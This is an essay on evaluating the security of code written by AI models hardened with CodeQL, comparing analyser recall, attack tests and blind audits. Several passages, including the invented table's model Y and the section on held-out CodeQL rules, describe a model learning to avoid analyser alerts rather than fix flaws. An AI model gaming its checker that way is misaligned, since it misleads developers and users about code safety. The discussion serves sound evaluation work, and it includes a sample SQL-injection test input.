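In *QLCoder*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured CodeQL's recall on vulnerabilities already found and fixed in real software. They ran CodeQL 2.22.2, from July 2025, on CWE-Bench-Java, a collection of publicly registered vulnerabilities in Java projects of up to 1.5 million lines. They counted a vulnerability as detected if at least one path CodeQL reported ran through the code that developers later changed to fix it.

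By this definition, CodeQL's standard security queries found 26 of the 130 vulnerabilities in the comparison (20 per cent). Wang and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose CWEs CodeQL's queries support, so the low figure is not due to types of weakness that CodeQL does not cover.

QLCoder itself found 80 per cent. It is a language-model agent that uses the description of a known vulnerability and its repair to write a CodeQL query for that one case. It cannot serve as a general gate, because it requires this information in advance. But its success suggests that CodeQL could detect most of these flaws with the right rules, and that much of the problem is therefore in the standard queries rather than the underlying analysis.

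The 20 per cent figure may not apply to short generated functions. In large projects, untrusted data often passes through several files and unfamiliar libraries before reaching the dangerous operation, and CodeQL can lose track of it at any step. Many open-source projects also already use analysers, so the vulnerabilities that remain to be registered may be unusually hard to detect. Both factors suggest higher recall on short functions. But a short function often lacks the source of untrusted data, such as a web page, that CodeQL needs in order to raise an alert.

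Recall can vary widely even within one study. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged about 5 per cent of the working but insecure programs on one of Lunghi and colleagues' benchmarks, and 80 to 94 per cent on RiskyPy, where alerts are common by design. To know its gate's recall, a company would have to measure it on its own model's code.

### Adding a different analyser

Suppose the company adds a second analyser that detects half of all flaws and whose misses are unrelated to CodeQL's. It would catch half of what gets past the first gate. The number of flawed programs shipped would fall from 20 to 10 in Case A, from 26 to 13 in Case B, and from 11 to 5 or 6 in Case C.

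Real analysers overlap more than this. In Firouzi and Ghafari's manual review of GPT-4o's code, Semgrep caught 54 per cent of all vulnerable programs but only 36 per cent of those that CodeQL missed. The second percentage assumes that the overlap figure counts programs that both tools flagged.

At the 36 per cent rate, Semgrep would catch about seven of the 20 flawed programs that pass the gate in Case A. It would also wrongly block about 25 of the 78 secure programs, based on the manual review, where it flagged roughly a third of the secure programs.

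Two analysers can also miss the same flaws. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) scanned 1,355 Python files with Bandit and Semgrep, and neither tool found anything in 654 of them. A language model then looked for possible vulnerabilities in those files and tried to exploit each one by running the code in an isolated environment. It confirmed at least one vulnerability in 83 of them, or 12.7 per cent.

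This percentage does not predict how often flaws in ordinary generated code will go undetected, because most of the confirmed cases came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs. The same model proposed and confirmed the vulnerabilities, and Pourleyli and colleagues acknowledge that it may have repeated its own mistakes. The model also tested only the files in which it had first suspected a flaw, so it may have missed flaws in the rest.

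Nine confirmed cases involved password hashes that take too little computation (CWE-916), a weakness that neither Bandit nor Semgrep reported anywhere in the collection. Another six involved missing authorisation checks. A third analyser might have a rule for the hashes, but general rules usually can't identify missing authorisation checks, because who should have access to what depends on the application.

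A language model can look for such flaws. *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) describes GitHub's AI detections, which extend scanning to languages and frameworks that CodeQL does not support. They may help with unfamiliar libraries, but GitHub does not present them as a second check on code that CodeQL has already passed. Copilot's code review comes closer to a second check, although a reviewing model may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code if the two are closely related.

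### The case for keeping a shared gate

A shared analyser still saves work. In Case A, hardening reduces the number of blocked programs from 20 to two, and repairs can require a lot of extra text. On the two benchmarks where analysers often raised alerts, Lunghi and colleagues' models wrote roughly five to ten times as much text with FDSP as without it. A model that avoids the flagged pattern at the first attempt doesn't have to write this extra text.

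A gate that blocks every alert stops any program that matches one of its rules, whereas a hardened model only makes certain flaws less likely. Removing the gate in Case A would increase the number of flawed programs shipped from 20 to 22. The gate also checks code written by people, which changes to the model cannot improve.

Training affects only some of the weaknesses that the pipeline check covers. SafeCoder's training pairs cover 23 CWEs, while CodeQL's default queries cover well over a hundred, and SafeCoder made little difference to most models on CWEs outside its training data. For those CWEs, the check should catch about the same share of flaws in the hardened model's code as in the base model's.

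GitHub also keeps adding rules to CodeQL, but the labels used to train a model don't change. If an older version labelled a pandas query as secure, the model may keep writing it, while a gate that runs a newer version can flag it. Under default setup, the weekly scan can also find the flaw in code that passed the gate months earlier.

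## How can security be tested independently of the training analyser?

A test that isolates the effect of using the same analyser for training and testing needs at least six scores. The base model and the hardened model answer the same prompts, and researchers score each model's programs in three ways: with the training analyser, with a held-out analyser, and with a check that does not depend on an analyser's rules, such as running an attack or having people read the code. Each score should count only programs that are secure and also work, as secure-pass@1 does.

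The table gives invented results for two models hardened using CodeQL. It shows the percentage of 1,000 programs judged secure, assuming that every program works.

| Check | Base model | Hardened model X | Hardened model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (training analyser) | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Held-out analyser | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| Attack tests | 50 | 74 | 51 |

Model X has probably learned real repairs. Its gain is largest in the attack tests, as expected if both analysers miss a constant share of the flaws.

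Model Y improves by 20 points under CodeQL but hardly at all under the other two checks. It most likely learned to avoid alerts, either by writing flaws that CodeQL misses or by avoiding safe code that CodeQL wrongly flags. But the other two checks may not cover what it learned. If the attack tests try only SQL injection and path traversal, they will miss an improvement in password hashing. Splitting the scores by CWE helps to rule this out, as does reading some of the answers that no longer trigger an alert. Chance can also move the difference in scores by four or five points with 1,000 independent programs from each model, and by about 14 points with 100.

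A stricter design is to train two hardened models on the same candidate examples, labelled by CodeQL for one model and by Semgrep for the other, and then score both models with both analysers. If each model does best under the analyser that labelled its data, the likely cause is using the same analyser for training and testing. No published study appears to have done this.

### Held-out rules within CodeQL

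An option that takes less work is to keep the analyser and change the rules. Sun and colleagues did this in their study of model editing, which alters a small set of a model's weights directly. They took 710 of SVEN's hand-selected pairs, gave each model the code just before a repair, and edited the weights so that the model would continue with the repaired version. The editing method UltraEdit calculates the change without repeated rounds of training and takes 50 to 100 seconds for most models. They compared editing with CoSec, which leaves the weights alone and uses a second, usually smaller model to shift the choice of tokens as the main model writes code.

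The study uses 17 CodeQL rules to test the nine CWEs in these pairs (seen) and a separate set of 24 rules to test 17 other CWEs (unseen). The table shows the change from the base model in percentage points, averaged over three sampling temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks its tokens). The last column is the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt.

| Model | UltraEdit, seen CWEs | UltraEdit, unseen CWEs | CoSec, unseen CWEs | UltraEdit, HumanEval |
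|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.8 | +0.1 | +5.7 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +6.1 | −0.5 | +5.6 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | +2.8 | +7.6 | +1.4 | −13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +3.1 | −0.6 | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| CodeGen-6B | +7.6 | +15.5 | +3.6 | −9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | +1.3 | −1.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |

UltraEdit raised the security ratio on unseen CWEs by more than a fraction of a point for only two models, the same two that lost much of their programming ability. At the highest temperature, CodeGen's ratio on unseen CWEs rose from 54.9 to 78.9 per cent while its HumanEval score fell from 14.0 to 2.5 per cent. Sun and colleagues treat improvements on unseen CWEs as evidence that some security knowledge transfers, but a simpler explanation for these two models is that they wrote less code that does anything, which lowers the number of alerts under any set of rules.

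SafeEdit, the study's own method, is meant to repair this damage. After UltraEdit, it fine-tunes the model on ordinary programming examples, with a penalty that keeps the edited weights close to their new values. The study reports SafeEdit's results on unseen CWEs for the two Llama models only. The ratio rose from 49.3 to 54.8 per cent for the smaller model and from 53.6 to 54.3 per cent for the larger. CoSec did about as well on the smaller model (54.9) and better on the larger (59.3).

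Testing with separate CodeQL rules does not make the test independent, because the rules share the same data-flow analysis and the same descriptions of how data passes through library functions, as well as the same sources of untrusted data. If CodeQL has no description of a function that decodes a web request, it stops tracking the visitor's text at that point, whether the text is going to a database, a shell command or a file name. If a model has learned to route data through such a function, its code will look more secure even under rules the model was never trained on.

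Sun and colleagues added a test on CodeGuard+, in which a program must work and pass both CodeQL and SonarQube. SafeEdit raised secure-pass@1 for all eight models tested, from an average of 44.3 to 50.3 per cent. CoSec lowered it for seven of the eight, to an average of 36.6 per cent, despite its mostly positive results on unseen CWEs.

Some of SafeEdit's gain comes from better programming rather than better security, since its fine-tuning uses general coding exercises and the share of programs that passed their tests rose by about three points. Fine-tuning a base model on the same exercises without the security edits would have separated the two effects.

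### Running an attack

Instead of looking for suspicious code, a researcher can run the program and try to break it. Suppose a version of `show_user` returns a list of matching names from a small test database that contains Alice and Bob. Two short tests are enough to check this version for one attack:

```python
def test_function():
    assert show_user("alice") == ["alice"]

def test_security():
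    assert show_user("' OR '1'='1") == []
```

A vulnerable version passes the first test and fails the second, because it returns both names. The result is the same whether the query goes through `cursor.execute` or pandas. Code that uses a custom check such as `is_plain_name` passes if the check stops the attack. An empty function fails the first test.

*CWEval* tests security by running the code, using 119 tasks in five programming languages. Its security tests check for the effects of a successful attack. For attacks that make a program hang, the test sets a time limit. To catch C programs that read outside an array, the test compiles the code with a tool that reports invalid memory access. Each task also has two reference solutions. One works but is insecure, and must fail the security test. The other must pass all the tests, which shows that a secure solution exists.

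The researchers built these tests because they distrusted static analysis of generated code, including the CodeQL rule for web addresses, which small edits could get past. They argue that fixed rules cannot cover all the ways to write the same behaviour. Other analysers have problems too. CyberSecEval, an earlier benchmark, consists of code that its own analyser had flagged, but only 562 of its 1,916 vulnerable samples still triggered that analyser when run again, because many were incomplete fragments.

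*CWEval* also compares CodeLlama-7B with SafeCoder's hardened version of it. The hardened model wrote code that was both working and secure in 7.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 13.8 per cent for the base model. Hardening halved the share that worked at all, from 30.8 to 15.4 per cent. Among working programs, 45 per cent of the base model's and 48 per cent of the hardened model's were secure, so hardening made almost no difference to the security of working code. In SafeCoder's own evaluation with CodeQL, every hardened model had scored around 90 per cent.

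This looks like model Y in the invented table, but the two evaluations used different tasks as well as different checks. *CWEval* suggests that the hardened model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive operations altogether. The paper has no control model that received the same instruction tuning without the security examples, so ordinary tuning, or a prompt format that suited the base model better, could also explain some of the lost functionality.

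Newer comparisons on the same tasks show that the outcome often depends on whether the programs work. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested methods that act during generation. With one of them, CodeGuarder, the share of working programs from the open-weight models was 17.6 per cent lower than with plain prompting, and the share that was both working and secure hardly changed. Reporting function and security separately can hide this, even when both are measured on the same tasks. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) points out that a model can write one program that works and another that is secure without writing one that is both.

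### What attack tests miss

A test covers only the attacks that somebody wrote into it. A program that blocks only the text `' OR '` passes the test above but remains open to other injections. *SeCodePLT* (2024), which describes the benchmark that Yan and Yao used for DuoSteer (where it is spelled SecCodePLT), states that passing every test does not guarantee correct code. Its Python tests run about 91 per cent of the lines in the code they check, but a test can run a line without trying every possible attack on it.

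For its C and C++ tasks, *SeCodePLT* uses real vulnerabilities, each with a known input that triggers it. It puts the model's function back into the original project, recompiles the project and runs it on that input. This gives strong evidence about whether the known flaw is present, but none about whether the function has a new flaw elsewhere.

Ordinary tests cannot detect some flaws. For example, a password-reset code from Python's predictable `random` module looks just like one from a secure generator. *SeCodePLT* falls back on static rules for such weaknesses, so even a benchmark built on running code may depend partly on pattern matching. Flaws that depend on precise timing, or on an access rule missing from the task description, are also hard to test for.

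Another limitation of *CWEval* is that its tasks avoid third-party libraries where possible, although this makes them easy to run and translate. CodeQL is known to miss vulnerabilities when it lacks descriptions of the libraries involved, such as pandas, so the benchmark rarely tests the kind of code where a model trained with CodeQL is most likely to have learned something wrong.

Yan and Yao's questions come from a benchmark that includes security tests, so running those tests on DuoSteer's programs would be a relatively easy way to check its CodeQL results.

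### Current models under attack tests

The newest results are for models without any special hardening. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran *CWEval* on 32 models, with 100 programs per task and model. In every family, the newest model wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed a security test ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

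Some weaknesses have barely changed, which the average does not show. Nearly all models still write code that lets an attacker forge log entries (CWE-117). The rate of insecure code also varies by programming language. On tasks that involved checking a digital signature (CWE-347), 73 per cent of the working Go programs were insecure but only 4 per cent of the Python ones, because the Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm. A base model and a hardened model must therefore complete the same tasks in the same languages, or the mix of tasks may account for the difference between their results.

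Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) set harder tasks in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They removed code from 150 real projects with known vulnerabilities and asked six coding agents to rewrite it, at three scales. The tests then repeated the original attack on the running program. The agents' code worked in 74 to 91 per cent of the tasks, but was also secure in only 16 to 25 per cent. Claude Fable 5 had the best result.

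About 13 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs worked but were insecure in the first study, compared with about 64 per cent in the second. The second study chose difficult vulnerabilities and had the model work as an agent in a large project. A score from attack tests is independent of CodeQL, but it still depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

Wu and colleagues found that agents handled memory errors securely most often, in 34 per cent of attempts, but prevented a program from revealing private data in only 0.7 per cent. The task descriptions never mentioned which data to withhold. The standard came from the real project's repair and security experts' judgement, so a low score partly measures whether an agent guessed an unstated policy.

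They also added a sentence to the prompts asking the model to write secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent. Any study of a hardened model should include such a reminder as a baseline, since it is easy to add and uses no analyser.

### Auditing the code without alerts

People can find flaws that neither a rule nor a prepared attack anticipates. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, the SecurityEval benchmark paper reported the targeted weakness in 18 per cent of Copilot's answers when CodeQL checked them and in 74 per cent when people read them.

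The programs that most need reading are those without an alert, because the analyser's missed flaws are all among them. Suppose researchers draw 200 unflagged programs at random from a hardened model's output and find 30 with a flaw. The estimate is 15 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a percentage, is:

```text
(p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )) / (1 + z²/n)
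```

With p = 0.15, n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval runs from about 11 to 21 per cent. This assumes that the programs are independent, but ten answers to one prompt tend to share the same mistake. It is better to draw one program per prompt or to use a method that allows for the grouping, as Santos de Moura and colleagues do.

On its own, this figure says nothing about whether hardening helped. Suppose the analyser flags 30 per cent of the base model's programs and 10 per cent of the hardened model's, all correctly. The measured gain is 20 points. In the hardened output, 15 per cent of the unflagged 90 per cent are flawed, so missed flaws make up 13.5 per cent of all programs. What that means depends on the same audit of the base model:

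| Flawed programs among 200 unflagged ones from the base model | Missed flaws as a share of all its programs | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (20%) | 14.0% | 20.5 points |
| 10 (5%) | 3.5% | 10 points |

In the first row, the analyser measured the gain almost exactly. In the second, half the measured gain is false because missed flaws rose by ten points. Auditing only the hardened model cannot distinguish these cases, so the hand check of SVEN's output did not settle which one applied.

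Even with two audits of 200 programs, the true gain in the first row could plausibly lie anywhere between 15 and 26 points. Halving that range takes four times as many programs. If the analyser also raises false alarms, the reviewers need a sample of flagged programs from each model.

The review should be blind, because reviewers who know which model wrote a program may look harder for flaws in the base model's code, and reviewers who know that CodeQL passed it may stop too early. To prevent this, a colleague mixes base and hardened programs, includes some that CodeQL flagged, and removes the model names and alerts. Two people then judge each program separately, and a third settles disagreements. They also need a written rule about who might call the function, since that determines whether an unchecked parameter is a flaw. Blinding is never perfect, because reviewers can recognise a hardened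 model by the repairs it uses most often.

### Cost, reproducibility and error

Attack tests and audits are independent of CodeQL's rules, but both take skilled work. Wu and colleagues needed five security experts for their tests. They discarded many existing tests, including some that inspected the source text and could be passed by adding a comment. Of 326 scenarios with new tests, 247 passed the checks, and the experts kept 150. Rerunning the finished tests takes little effort, whereas an audit must be redone for each new model. At five minutes a program, reading 200 programs from each of two models takes about 33 hours.

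| Check | Cost | Reproducibility | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other CodeQL rules | Very low | High, with the same version and rules | Same engine and library descriptions |
| Held-out analyser | Low | High, with the same version and rules | False alarms, and flaws that both tools miss |
| Attack tests | High to write, low to rerun | High, in a fixed environment | Attacks that nobody wrote a test for |
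| Blind audit | High every time | Moderate | Small samples, and disagreement about what counts as a flaw |

A language model costs less than a human reviewer, but it has to pass a test on labelled code first, because some model judges flagged nearly every secure program as insecure.

Sun and colleagues offer a reasonable defence of CodeQL as a proxy that makes large comparisons possible. Their settings require nearly 40,000 completions per model and method, far too many to review by hand, and other researchers can repeat the scan. They acknowledge that a clean result does not prove security, and they base their conclusions on relative trends.

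The test for seen CWEs has only 24 prompts, and results vary greatly between them, so generating more completions of the same prompts would hardly reduce the uncertainty. For the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B at the lowest temperature, the study's 95 per cent interval for the security ratio runs from 44 to 93 per cent.

To support using CodeQL as a proxy for security, the researchers read 40 outputs, half of which CodeQL had flagged. It had classified 37 correctly. It wrongly flagged one program that could not overflow its buffer, and missed two flaws, including one in a C program that used newly requested memory without checking that the request had succeeded. The paper reports a recall of 90.5 per cent, or 19 of 21 flaws.

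That figure holds for a sample in which half the programs have alerts. At a security ratio of 70 per cent, only 30 in every 100 programs have alerts. If CodeQL is right about 95 per cent of those 30 and misses flaws in 10 per cent of the other 70, its recall is about 80 per cent. Because the sample has only 20 unflagged programs, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60 to over 90 per cent.

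Even the lower end is well above CodeQL's recall in the other manual checks of generated code. This is partly because earlier researchers had picked many of the prompts to suit CodeQL, and 12 of the study's 41 rules were written for particular scenarios.

The argument from relative trends works best when CodeQL had no part in building the model. These edits meet that condition, since people selected their training pairs. For a model like DuoSteer, the trend is in doubt because training may have changed how many flaws CodeQL misses. CodeQL is still useful for quick comparisons during development, but the final claim needs attack tests or a blind audit of both models.

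### What a paper should disclose

Readers can judge how independent a result is only if they know exactly how the researchers used the analyser. A paper on a hardened model should state:

- the name and version of every analyser, and the date of the scan;
- the query suite or full list of rules, including custom ones, and any changes to what counts as untrusted input;
- which alerts made a program insecure, for example only those for the targeted CWE or only those above a certain severity;
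- whether the same analyser labelled or filtered training data, and which of its rules did so;
- whether its scores influenced the choice of settings, saved model versions or test questions, and how many alternatives the researchers tried;
- how many programs each model wrote, and how many the researchers removed as duplicates or because they did not compile;
- the results of at least one independent check on both the base and the hardened model, with intervals;
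- where to find the generated programs, so that others can scan them with a different tool.
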